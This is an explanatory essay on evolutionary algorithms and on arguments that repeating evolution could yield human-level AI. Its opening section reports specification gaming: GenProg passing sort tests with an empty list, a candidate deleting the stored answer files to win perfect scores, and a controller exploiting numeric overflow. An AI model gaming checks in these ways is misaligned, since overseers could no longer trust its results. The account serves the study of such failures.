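Thompson's circuit did what the score rewarded, on the chip where he had tested it. Doing what the score rewards becomes a problem when the score contains a mistake. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of unexpected results, many from programs that achieved high scores in ways nobody had intended.

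GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them and counting the tests that the changed programs pass. One faulty program was supposed to sort numbers, and the tests checked whether its output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. In another experiment, the score compared a program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and all the other candidates received perfect scores.

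In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the brakes that stop an aircraft on a carrier. His simulator penalised stress on the aircraft and its pilot. The search soon produced controllers that earned almost perfect scores by applying enormous forces. The numbers were too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle stop.

A third kind of problem comes from leaving out a requirement that seems too obvious to state. One evolved lens system was twice as good as earlier designs according to the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

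Lehman and colleagues chose these accounts from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so they don't show how often such failures happen. The researchers still think that a mismatch between what they want and what they reward is probably the most common way these algorithms surprise them. This happens because a shortcut that raises the score counts as an improvement, and it is often easier to reach than the intended solution. Researchers can usually close a loophole once they find it, but finding it requires looking at what the design does, because a design that exploits a loophole still scores well.

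### Human-competitive results

To measure progress, Koza and others have collected evolved results that compare well with human work. By 2010 his list had more than 70 from genetic programming alone. The Humies have awarded prizes for such results since 2004, and the prizes now total $10,000 a year.

Humies' *Call For Entries* accepts a result that meets at least one of four criteria:

- It would qualify today as a patentable new invention.
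- A peer-reviewed scientific journal has published it as a new result whose value doesn't depend on its having come from evolution.
- It beats the latest human solution to a long-standing or unsolved problem of undisputed difficulty.
- It wins a regulated competition against people or programs written by people.

The organisers also want the standard to come from someone other than the entrants, their institutions or their close associates. These rules took effect in 2026. Under the earlier eight criteria, a result could also qualify by matching something scientists had considered new when it first appeared, or by reproducing an invention patented in the past. Re-creating an old circuit could therefore count as human-competitive, even if engineers had long since found better ones.

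Entrants nominate themselves, choose the criteria they claim to meet, and argue their own case. Lohn, Hornby and Linden, for example, entered the ST5 antenna before it had flown. In 2025 the judges received 15 entries, named eight finalists and gave four prizes, according to the field's newsletter, SIGEvolution (*Volume 18, Issue 3*, 2025). The gold went to a system that recombined 169 policy models for the COVID-19 pandemic, which teams of experts had created for a competition. The result may well have been better than any of the original models, but it started from a great deal of human work.

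An entry form at the Humies (2026) shows how hard it can be to assign credit for a win. A team had won a programming contest with help from ShinkaEvolve, in which a language model rewrites programs. The entrants argue that ShinkaEvolve's changes made problems with 30 rooms solvable in the time available and contributed directly to the victory. But the team's human programmers also contributed, and the win alone doesn't show whether they would have lost without the evolved code.

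The archive shows that evolutionary algorithms have produced useful results in many fields, including medicine, cryptography and hardware design. It can't provide a success rate, because researchers don't enter their failures. A prize also doesn't establish that evolution was the best method for the problem. Establishing that would require giving other search methods the same amount of computation. The number of winners is a poor measure of progress, since the organisers divide a fixed sum among a few entries each year.

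### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved a theorem that people sometimes cite as a reason to expect little from evolutionary search. It concerns a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. Consider every possible way of assigning scores to the candidates, and give each assignment f equal weight. For any two search algorithms A and B that never test the same candidate twice,

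Σ_f P(d | f, m, A) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, B),

where m is the number of tests, d is any particular sequence of m scores, and P is the probability that the algorithm observes that sequence. On average over all assignments, then, every such algorithm performs equally well, including one that tests candidates in random order.

This is because, under this average, the scores already seen don't help predict the others. Suppose the candidates are the four strings 00, 01, 10 and 11, each with a score of 0 or 1, which gives 16 possible assignments of scores. If 00 and 01 have both scored 1, four assignments remain. The strings 10 and 11 each score 1 in two of these and 0 in the other two, so no rule for choosing the next string can do better than a guess.

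The theorem allows evolution to beat random search on real problems, because real problems are a tiny and unusual part of this collection. There are 2^(2^100) ways to assign a score of 0 or 1 to every 100-bit string, and computer programs of up to a million bits can describe fewer than 2^1,000,001 of them. Almost all the others are random noise that nobody could write down. In the problems engineers work on, similar candidates often have similar scores, as when bending a wire slightly barely changes an antenna's signal.

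The theorem rules out a search method that works well on every conceivable problem. If evolution beats random search on antennas, the reason must be something about antennas and how the engineers encode them. The theorem leaves open whether natural selection needed great luck to produce intelligence, since physics and chemistry don't assign fitness to organisms at random.

### Where the method works and where it stalls

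In all three main examples, candidates could be tested quickly enough to make evolution practical. Thompson ran 250,000 tests at five seconds each. If every test had taken an hour, the run would have lasted more than 28 years. Linden and colleagues describe a search through millions of possible antennas, which is practical only with a fast simulator. In symbolic regression, computing a candidate's error on a small dataset takes a fraction of a second.

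The searches also had no usable gradient for the most important choices, such as whether to replace a plus sign with a multiplication sign or how to rewire a logic cell.

Finally, the encodings were compact. A few instructions describe a bent wire, and a useful formula may contain a dozen symbols. Thompson's 1,800 bits gave a larger search space, but his graded score let the circuit improve gradually.

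Larger programs are much harder to evolve. With four arithmetic operations, and only x and 1 as end points, there are 256 trees with two operations, about 3.6 × 10^13 with ten, and about 1.5 × 10^28 with twenty. Many of these trees compute the same function, and evolution doesn't have to examine them all. But a random change to a long program is also more likely to break something that other parts depend on, and bloat makes each test slower. Genetic programming has therefore done better at finding short formulas and repairing existing software than at writing substantial programs from nothing.

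## Evolving neural networks and digital organisms, 1989 to 2015

### Control problems without a teacher

Backpropagation can compute how to change a network's weights (the parameters on its connections) only when the error in each output is known, and in many control problems it isn't. For example, a network might have to balance a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right fifty times a second. The experimenter can time how long the pole stays up, but doesn't know the best push at each moment. The push that caused the pole to fall may also have come well before the fall, a difficulty known as delayed reward. An evolutionary algorithm avoids both problems because it scores the whole attempt and doesn't need to evaluate individual pushes.

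Researchers had another reason to try evolution on tasks that need memory. A recurrent network has connections that feed its earlier activity back into it, so its output can depend on the past. Backpropagation has to work back through every time step of such a network, and over many steps the derivatives tend to shrink almost to zero or grow out of control. Evolution doesn't need derivatives, so it can adjust recurrent connections in the same way as any others.

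Evolving neural networks is called neuroevolution. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) cites studies in which neuroevolution learned to balance one pole and to control a robot arm faster than two established reinforcement learning methods. Those methods learn by trial and error, estimating the value of each action in each situation. The studies are modest evidence because they came from Miikkulainen's own group and the tasks were small.

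### Why crossover breaks networks

The simplest way to evolve a neural network is to fix its structure, write its weights as a string, and apply the usual mutation and crossover. Mutation works reasonably well, but crossover often produces a child network that performs badly, and researchers had recognised why by 1989.

Suppose a network has three hidden neurons (neurons between the inputs and the outputs), A, B and C, and each does a different part of the job. Their order in the string doesn't affect what the network computes, so [A, B, C] and [C, B, A] are equally good. If crossover cuts both strings after the first neuron, the children are [A, B, A], which lacks C, and [C, B, C], which lacks A.

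A network's n hidden neurons can be listed in n! equivalent orders, which is 6 for three neurons and about 3.6 million for ten. Two good parents are therefore unlikely to have their neurons in the same order. If their structures also differ, genes in the same position may be unrelated. Some researchers, including Peter Angeline's group in 1993, gave up crossover for networks.

### NEAT

Stanley and Miikkulainen's method, NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies (NEAT), evolves a network's structure together with its weights. It starts with the smallest possible networks, in which every input connects directly to the outputs, with no hidden neurons. Each connection has a gene that records which two neurons the connection joins, its weight, whether it is switched on, and an identifying number.

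Most mutations change weights, but two kinds add structure. One adds a connection between two unconnected neurons. The other splits an existing connection by inserting a new neuron. It disables the old connection, gives the connection into the new neuron a weight of 1, and gives the connection out of it the old connection's weight. The network therefore behaves almost as before, and later mutations can adjust the new connections.

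NEAT solves the crossover problem using the identifying numbers, which Stanley and Miikkulainen call historical markings. Whenever a mutation creates a new connection, the algorithm gives it the next number from a global counter, which all its descendants inherit. If the same mutation occurs twice in one generation, both new connections get the same number. Two genes with the same number therefore have the same origin, even if their networks have become very different.

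For example, one parent might have genes 1 to 6, and the other genes 1 to 5 and 7. The child takes each of genes 1 to 5 from either parent at random. It takes the unmatched gene from the parent that scored better, so if the second parent scored better, the child gets gene 7 and not gene 6.

New structure usually lowers a network's score at first, because its weights have not had time to adjust. To stop selection from removing it at once, NEAT divides the population into species of similar networks. The distance between two networks is

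δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W,

where W is the average difference between the weights of matching genes. E counts the unmatched genes with numbers beyond the other parent's highest, and D counts the other unmatched genes. N adjusts for size and equals 1 for small networks. In most of the experiments c₁ and c₂ were 1, c₃ was 0.4, and networks further apart than 3 belonged to different species. The two parents above have two unmatched genes. If their weights differ by 0.5 on average, the distance is 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 2.2, so they belong together. One more unmatched gene would separate them.

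The algorithm then divides each network's score by the number of networks in its species. These adjusted scores add up to the species' average score, and the algorithm gives each species children in proportion to that average. A species of five networks therefore gets as many children as a species of a hundred with the same average, so a new structure has some time to improve before a larger species crowds it out.

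### Pole balancing and ablations

Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT on a cart with two poles, one a metre long and the other ten centimetres. The network had to keep both upright for about half an hour of simulated time. In the harder version, it received only positions and had to infer the speeds, which requires memory. The score for this version penalised oscillation because a network could otherwise succeed by shaking the cart rapidly.

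| Method | What it evolves | Evaluations, speeds given | Evaluations, speeds hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evolutionary programming | Weights, by mutation only | 307,200 | |
| Conventional neuroevolution | Weights, with crossover | 80,000 | |
| SANE | One population of neurons | 12,600 | |
| Cellular Encoding | Rules for growing a network | | 840,000 |
| ESP | A population of neurons for each position | 3,800 | 169,466 |
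| NEAT | Weights and structure | 3,600 | 33,184 |

NEAT's small lead over ESP on the easier task is not statistically significant. On the harder task, NEAT needed about a fifth as many evaluations as ESP. ESP often got stuck and had to restart about four times per solution, while NEAT never did. Without the restarts, the two worked at similar speeds, so NEAT's advantage came from not getting stuck. The figures for the other methods came from earlier papers, and none of the methods compared used gradients.

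The researchers also removed parts of NEAT one at a time and repeated the easier task.

| Version | Evaluations when successful | Runs that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed structure with ten hidden neurons | 30,239 | 80% |
| No species, random starting structures | 25,600 | 25% |
| Random starting structures | 23,033 | 5% |
| No crossover | 5,557 | 0% |
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0% |

Starting with small networks mattered most, because fewer weights mean fewer dimensions to search, and NEAT's solutions to this task had at most four hidden neurons. Removing species appeared almost as harmful, but that version also had to start with random structures, because no new structure would have survived without species. Compared with the version that kept species but also started randomly, it was only slightly slower when it succeeded but failed five times as often. Crossover, which the historical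 markings had made possible, was not essential but cut the number of evaluations by about a third.

### CMA-ES

NEAT is designed to keep the number of weights small. Another approach is to keep all the parameters and learn which directions are worth searching. The one-fifth rule adjusts a single step size shared by all directions, which works poorly in a long, narrow valley because steps short enough to stay between the walls make little progress along the floor.

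The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), which Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier introduced in 1996, learns the shape of the valley as it goes. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, gives the rule for drawing new candidates:

x = m + σ × N(0, C).

Here m is the centre of the search, σ is the overall step size, and N(0, C) is a random vector from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix C. This matrix is a table with one row and one column for each parameter. Its diagonal entries set how widely each parameter varies, and the other entries set how strongly pairs of parameters vary together. The cloud of candidates can therefore be long in some directions, narrow in others, and tilted at any angle.

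Each generation has four steps.

1. Draw a batch of candidates and rank them by score. The default batch is small, with only 17 candidates for 100 parameters.
2. Move the centre m to a weighted average of the better half.
3. Stretch C in the directions of the steps that did well.
4. Adjust σ. If the centre's recent moves have pointed the same way, make the steps longer. If they have cancelled out, make them shorter.

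A simplified example with two parameters shows how the third step works. Suppose C starts with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which describes a circle, and the best step was (1, 1). Multiplying each component of that step by itself and by the other gives a two-by-two table of ones. If the new C is 80% of the old one plus 20% of this table, its diagonal entries stay at 1 and the others rise to 0.2. The variance along the direction (1, 1) rises to 1.2, and the variance at right angles to it falls to 0.8. After many such updates, most steps run along the valley.

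On a smooth bowl-shaped landscape, C comes to approximate the inverse of the table of second derivatives, which describes how the landscape curves. Some gradient methods estimate the same table, but CMA-ES uses only the ranking of candidates. Hansen reports that this can reduce the number of evaluations needed by orders of magnitude when the parameters have very different scales or depend on one another. He adds that the best choice of C has strong experimental support but no rigorous proof.

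The size of the matrix limits the method. With n parameters it has n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries, which is 5,050 for a hundred parameters and about 500 billion for a million. Drawing each candidate takes on the order of n² operations. Hansen's formula for the time this took on an old 2.5 GHz processor, excluding the time to compute the score, gives a third of a millisecond per candidate for 100 parameters, three seconds for 10,000, and more than eight hours for a million. The matrix also takes longer to learn as n grows, because the default learning rates shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n². Evolving networks with millions of parameters therefore required simpler methods.

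Researchers are still extending CMA-ES for problems with fewer parameters and no usable gradient. *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026), for instance, presents a software framework for modern evolution strategies.

### Novelty search

Although CMA-ES learns the shape of a valley, Hansen notes that it can still end in a local optimum, and that larger populations make this less likely. A deceptive score rewards moving away from the solution, and the all-zeros trap in the 100-bit example was an extreme case.

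Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, used a maze to build a more natural case. A network evolved by NEAT steered a simulated robot, using six sensors for the distance to the nearest obstacle and four for the direction of the goal. The obvious score is how close the robot is to the goal at the end of its run, but selection on this score favoured the wrong robots. The maze had dead ends near the goal, and the correct route first led away from it, so a robot in one of these dead ends scored better than one partway along the correct route.

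Lehman and Stanley removed the goal from the score. They rewarded each robot for behaving differently from earlier ones, and used the goal only to decide when to stop. They called this novelty search. In the maze, the place where a robot finishes can describe its behaviour. Its novelty is the average distance to its k nearest neighbours among the current population and an archive of past discoveries:

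ρ = (d₁ + d₂ + ... + d_k) / k.

With k = 3, a robot that finishes 2, 3 and 4 metres from its nearest neighbours scores 3, the average of those distances. A robot that finishes in a crowded dead end, at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres, scores 0.2. The first robot to reach a dead end scores high, but later ones score lower and lower, so the search spreads into parts of the maze that no robot has reached.

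Novelty search solved the easier of two mazes in significantly fewer evaluations than search for the goal. On the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in nearly every run, while search for the goal almost always failed. In another experiment, novelty search produced two-legged robots that walked significantly further than robots selected for distance. These results are strong evidence that selecting for a sensible-looking score can work worse than selecting without a goal.

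The maze experiments don't show that ignoring the goal is a good general policy. The experimenters chose to describe behaviour by the robot's final position, which is what matters in a maze. Lehman and Stanley say that the measure of novelty has to fit the problem, and that the method works best on problems whose constraints limit the possible behaviours. Maze walls limit behaviour well, because many different networks finish in the same place.

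Novelty search has far more to explore when a problem allows more kinds of behaviour. If each aspect of behaviour has ten distinguishable values, two aspects give 100 combinations and ten aspects give ten billion, nearly all of which may be useless. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, state that novelty search does not work well in very large behaviour spaces, which is why researchers have proposed many ways to combine it with a score for performance. Lehman and Stanley found that their maze result held when they used more dimensions to describe behaviour, but the robot was still in the same kind of maze, with limited places to go.

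### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune's algorithm, the Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites (MAP-Elites), searches for solutions that are varied and perform well. The user chooses a score and a few features, then divides the range of each feature into intervals. For simulated robots, the score might be speed and the features height and weight. Ten intervals per feature give a grid of 100 cells, and the algorithm looks for the fastest robot in each cell.

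The algorithm begins with some random robots and places each in the cell for its height and weight. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes a mutated copy of the robot there, and measures the copy's speed, height and weight. The copy goes into its own cell if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot. A short robot never competes with a tall one, so a promising but slow design can survive until later changes improve it.

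Mutating a candidate from one cell can also produce a better candidate for another. For example, a mutation may turn a good tall robot into a short one that beats every short robot found so far. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than separate searches did. They also report that it often finds a better overall winner than standard methods because it explores more widely, though they describe their data as preliminary.

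The user still has to choose features that matter, and the number of cells grows as quickly as the number of behaviours in novelty search. Some cells may remain empty because no robot could fit them or because the search hasn't found one that does. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) acknowledge in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that filling the other cells takes many evaluations. They argue that the best candidates in different cells usually have much in common, so a search could save evaluations by reusing what they share.

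### Virtual creatures and self-copying programs

All these algorithms solve a problem that an experimenter has set. Other researchers wanted to reproduce evolution's apparent ability to keep inventing. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controlling networks of creatures made of jointed blocks, in a simulation with gravity and water. He scored them on tasks such as swimming and walking, and they evolved various ways to move, some of them lifelike. Some of the creatures he scored for speed on land evolved tall bodies and gained speed by falling over, so he had to let them settle before measuring their speed.

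Sims also made pairs of creatures compete for a block placed between them, so each creature's score depended on its opponents. Such contests can in principle keep raising the standard, because a better opponent makes the task harder. Lehman and Stanley count Sims's work among the impressive successes of this approach, but list several common ways it fails. The competitors may settle for mediocre strategies, cycle through the same strategies without improving, or become so unequal that the weaker side no longer learns from losing.

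Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a system in which self-copying programs competed for time and memory on a virtual computer. He assigned them no task, and copying errors supplied the variation. Some programs evolved into parasites that reproduced by running their neighbours' copying code, and others then evolved resistance. Ray had not specified the parasites or the resistance in advance. But Tierra and similar systems eventually stopped producing novelty.

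### The Avida experiment

Researchers used Avida, a later system of the same kind, to test how complex functions evolve. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reports an experiment with populations of 3,600 programs. Each population began as identical copies of a handwritten ancestor with 50 instructions, of which 15 let it copy itself and 35 did nothing. Copying errors could replace, insert or delete instructions. Each new program took the place of a neighbour or its own parent.

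A program could get more computing time by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The hardest was EQU, which outputs a 1 wherever two strings have the same bit and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's only logic instruction is nand, and EQU requires at least five uses of it. The shortest program the researchers could write to perform EQU had 19 instructions.

| Functions | Uses of nand needed | Computing time multiplied by |
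| --- | --- | --- |
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR_N | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND_N | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

The rewards multiply, so a program that performs all nine functions gets 2^25, or about 34 million, times the basic allowance for its length. Each function is rewarded only once, and an output with even one wrong bit earns nothing.

Lenski and colleagues ran 50 populations with all nine rewards, and EQU evolved in 23. They ran another 50 in which only EQU earned a reward, and it evolved in none. The second group tested more distinct programs on average (about 21.5 million per population, versus 12.2 million), so a shorter search does not explain the difference.

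They then removed the rewards for one or two of the simpler functions, in all 36 possible ways, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved in 124 of the 360 populations, and at least once in every set of ten, so no single simpler function or pair of them was necessary. Evolution needed enough useful intermediate functions, but it could reach EQU by many different routes.

The researchers could trace these routes exactly because the computer kept a complete record of ancestry. In the population they studied most closely, EQU appeared after 111 steps, where a step is a generation in which a program on the line of descent leading to EQU differed from its parent. Forty-five of the steps were beneficial, 48 made no difference, and 18 were harmful. The last step before EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and reduced its rate of reproduction by more than half. When the researchers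 reversed that mutation in the first program to perform EQU, the program could no longer perform it. In three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, its appearance depended on a harmful mutation in the step immediately before.

That first program had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed EQU. Evolution could still build it gradually, because 22 of those 35 instructions were also necessary for simpler functions, and only the last mutation had to occur by chance in the right place. A biologist who saw only the finished program might wrongly conclude that it could not have evolved gradually.

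An obvious objection is that the researchers made success likely by rewarding functions that build on one another. Lenski and colleagues reply that, according to evolutionary theory, complex features arise in just this way, and that the experiment confirmed they don't arise without the intermediate rewards. This is a sound defence of the theory, but Avida's designers provided those rewards, so the experiment can't show how often such rewards occur in nature, which is the hard part of judging how easily intelligence evolves.

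### Evolution that doesn't stop

Avida rewarded only nine logic functions, so a program that could perform them all had none left to discover. Life on Earth has produced new forms for billions of years, partly because organisms become part of one another's environments. Researchers use the term open-ended evolution for a process that keeps producing new and more complex forms, though they disagree about the exact definition.

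The systems built up to 2011 fell well short of the standard set by life. Lehman and Stanley describe PolyWorld, a simulated world in which creatures evolved flocking and foraging although nobody had specified either behaviour. Innovation in PolyWorld eventually slowed. A later system, Geb, passed a formal test for open-endedness but did not approach the diversity or complexity of nature. A system can therefore pass such a test without achieving what researchers had hoped the test would detect.

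Many researchers concluded that they needed richer, more lifelike worlds. Lehman and Stanley suggest that selection itself may be part of the problem, because strong competition eliminates unusual forms before they can evolve further. They draw on biologists, including Stephen Jay Gould, who argue that life's maximum complexity rose largely through undirected drift away from a minimum, since nothing much simpler than a cell can reproduce. Novelty search imitates this process by producing new forms without requiring them to aid survival. Others define open-endedness as the continued production of useful adaptations, a definition novelty search would not meet even if it never ran out of new behaviours.

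Tierra and Avida both began with a program that a person had written to copy itself. In 2024, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google started with short random programs instead. They repeatedly joined two programs, ran the result, and split it again, so the programs could overwrite themselves and each other. They did not score the programs, but self-copying ones often appeared and spread. The experiment therefore did not need a hand-written self-copying program, although the researchers still chose a programming language in which copying was fairly easy.

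Also in 2024, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues automated the search for simulated worlds that keep changing. They used a neural network trained on images and text to compare each world at different times, and favoured worlds whose later states differed most from earlier ones. Researchers can examine far more worlds this way than they could watch themselves, but the results depend on the network's measure of difference. A world can keep looking new without becoming more complex, and neither project produced a growth in complexity comparable with life's.

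## The argument from evolution to AI, 1976 to 2012

No simulated population has evolved anything close to a human mind. People who argue that engineers can build one have therefore pointed to natural evolution, which did produce such minds, and compared what it can do with what engineers can do. Between 1976 and 2012, their argument developed from an analogy with aircraft into an estimate of the computing power needed to repeat evolution.

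### Moravec's comparison with flight

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) reasoned that if intelligence evolved separately in several lineages, it may be easier to build than people assume. Vertebrates and molluscs descend from a hydra-like common ancestor with only a simple net of nerves, yet both groups include species he considered intelligent. In one film he cited, an octopus probes a corked fishbowl with a lobster inside, retreats to its lair several times, and finally pulls out the cork.

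Natural selection also had limited time and worked by trial and error. Moravec thought it succeeded because it built in stages, from molecules to cells to organs to animals. This takes far fewer trials than assembling everything at once, as Friedberg's group found when they divided their problems into parts. Engineers can build in stages too, and they can exchange ideas and predict the results of simple changes before trying them. Moravec concluded that people should be confident of matching evolved intelligence "in short order".

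Moravec's comparison with flight was mainly about power. Flight was extremely difficult with engines that were too weak for their weight, such as those in Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft. With enough power, even crude aircraft flew, and designers could refine the aerodynamics afterwards. Moravec thought AI researchers were in Langley's position because their computers were too slow.

He used human vision to estimate how much faster computers needed to be. By his calculation, the visual system performs about 10,000 simple operations a second, such as detecting edges, each on a million-pixel image. The PDP-10, a standard computer in AI research, took 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced this to about 100,000 because a computer could skip some of the work. He thought advances in electronics could close a millionfold gap within ten years.

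Later the same month, a reviewer replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). The reviewer was apparently the AI pioneer John McCarthy, whose initials are on the computer file. He saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times faster. He pointed out that, by Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 needed only 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to process an image fully, and a newer model about nine hours. If speed were the only obstacle, researchers could already have demonstrated human-level vision by waiting that long for each image.

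This is a good reply, because an aircraft with too little power doesn't fly at all, while a computer with too little power still runs the same program, only slowly. Moravec's argument about research was stronger. Someone who waits two days for each image can test few ideas, and faster computers let people compare methods by experiment. The reviewer agreed that the shortest path to AI might well include a million-fold increase in speed.

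Moravec softened his forecast in the 1978 revision of *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), where he expected the task to take about as long as other technological accomplishments. He also stated the premise behind the comparison, that if something has evolved naturally, designing an equally good one is not impossibly difficult. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how long the design would take. Living cells evolved naturally, for example, but in 1978 nobody could build one from simple chemicals.

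Two decades later, in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he estimated that the capacity of computers was growing about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems had during human evolution. But he added that advanced AI systems and robots had run for decades on computers about as powerful as an insect's brain. Even with more computing power, researchers would still have to work out which program to run.

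A sceptic could use the same comparison to argue that AI will take a very long time, since birds evolved over billions of generations. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* describes an imaginary sceptic before the age of flight who makes a similar argument, suspecting that engineers will have to evolve flying machines by adjusting the blueprints after each generation of crashes. Aircraft designers never had to do this, but they could measure lift and thrust directly, whereas AI researchers had no agreed measure of intelligence.

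### Legg's shortcut and Chalmers's premises

In *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed a formal measure of intelligence derived from a mathematical theory of ideal agents. The theory assumes unlimited computing power, so engineers can't simply use the measure as a fitness function.

Shulman and Bostrom report that Legg also defended the argument from evolution. He accepted that evolution's total computing resources were far out of reach, but thought people could repeat the relevant progress much faster and with much less computation. He reasoned that the key insights for AI lie in nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old, so engineers can skip the earlier evolution of cells and their chemistry. The 1976 reviewer had already remarked that most of evolution's time apparently went into very simple organisms.

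The computer scientist Eric Baum argued in 2004 that some of this early evolution does matter for AI, because the organisation of the genome is a valuable way to represent candidate solutions. Work on evolved programs and antennas partly supports him, since the encoding often determined whether small changes led to improvements.

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument as premises in *The Singularity* (2010). He used it to support the first step of a longer argument that machines will eventually far surpass people. He counts a machine as AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human.

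1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and defeaters are obstacles such as a disaster or a decision not to build AI. Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that people, unlike evolution, have intelligence and foresight, so in principle they should be able to produce intelligence much faster.

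An opponent could reply that evolution needed supernatural help, a history too complex to duplicate, or extraordinary luck. Chalmers responds by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, which also excludes extraordinary luck. This makes the second premise more plausible but the first less certain, because the fact that people evolved does not establish that they did so without such luck.

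Chalmers claimed only that the argument makes a prima facie case. He thought the main obstacle was software, not hardware. He would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put the probability of its arrival before 2100 at over one-half. He acknowledged that the pioneers of every approach to AI, including artificial evolution, had made optimistic predictions that ended in disappointment.

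### Two arguments, premise by premise

Chalmers's second premise leaves open how people would produce AI. Shulman and Bostrom's two versions, which treat evolution as an existence proof or as a recipe, make this explicit. They call the existence-proof version the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is not hard for evolution to produce.
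3. If human intelligence is not hard for evolution to produce, then human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably build it before too long.
5. Therefore, engineers will build human-level AI before long.

The recipe version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, has the same first two premises but replaces the next two with a claim about computers:

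1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is not hard for evolution to produce.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough for evolutionary algorithms to match, on a human timescale, all the optimisation that natural selection carried out on the way to human intelligence.
4. Therefore, evolutionary algorithms will before long produce results comparable to some of evolution's, including human-level intelligence.

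Both arguments assume that human intelligence was not hard to evolve, and both fail if it was a fluke. The argument from problem difficulty also assumes that a problem that was not hard for evolution is not hard for engineers. Engineers have far fewer trials than natural selection had, but they have some understanding, which natural selection lacked. How well that understanding makes up for the missing trials depends on the problem.

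Shulman and Bostrom warn that a defence of this step can easily be circular, because simply trusting AI researchers to find new methods assumes most of what the argument is supposed to prove. Independent evidence could come from engineers' record of matching other evolved abilities, such as flight, but it would have to include the abilities they haven't matched, since a list of successes alone would overstate that record.

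Shulman and Bostrom grant the premise that engineers will soon solve a problem that isn't extremely difficult. The strength of this premise depends on what "extremely difficult" means. If a problem that isn't extremely difficult is one that engineers could solve eventually, the premise doesn't support a prediction about timing. If it is one they could solve soon, the premise is trivial, and all the difficulty lies in inferring that engineers could soon produce intelligence because evolution produced it.

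The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends less on opinions about engineers, because people can try to estimate the computing power needed. But it also assumes that the same amount of search would produce a similar result. The Avida runs without intermediate rewards suggest that a computer could run as many trials as natural selection did and still fail if its fitness function didn't reward the right steps along the way.

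### The cost of repeating evolution

Since a test of intelligence plausibly requires running a brain, Shulman and Bostrom based their estimate on the number of neurons in the world.

About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. This estimate is deliberately high, since most smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons. Multiplying by ten to include birds, reptiles, mammals and small aquatic animals gives a total of 10^25. Humans add almost nothing to this total, because before agriculture they had fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

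The two researchers then suppose that a computer simulates all these neurons over a billion years of evolution, which is longer than nervous systems have existed. To finish in one year, it has to run a billion times faster than real time. The computing power required is

10^25 × 10^9 × c = 10^34 × c,

where c is the computing power needed to simulate one neuron in real time, in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). The value of c depends on how much detail the simulation includes.

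The last column of the table shows how long computers would take to reach the required power. It starts from 10^16 FLOP/s, the speed of Japan's K computer, then the fastest in the world. It assumes a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years, which Shulman and Bostrom give as the recent rate for ordinary computers.

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s required | Years of progress needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
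| Abstract models of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 121 to 127 |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 141 |
| Electrically realistic neuron (Hodgkin-Huxley) | 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10^40 | 161 |
| Detailed neuron with many compartments | 1.2 to 12 billion | 1.2 × 10^43 to 1.2 × 10^44 | 181 to 188 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper figure agrees with the table, but the lower one is about a thousand times too small for their own inputs. It would allow only one operation per neuron every 1,000 seconds. None of their neuron models uses so little computation, and they don't explain the difference, so the lower figure is probably a mistake.

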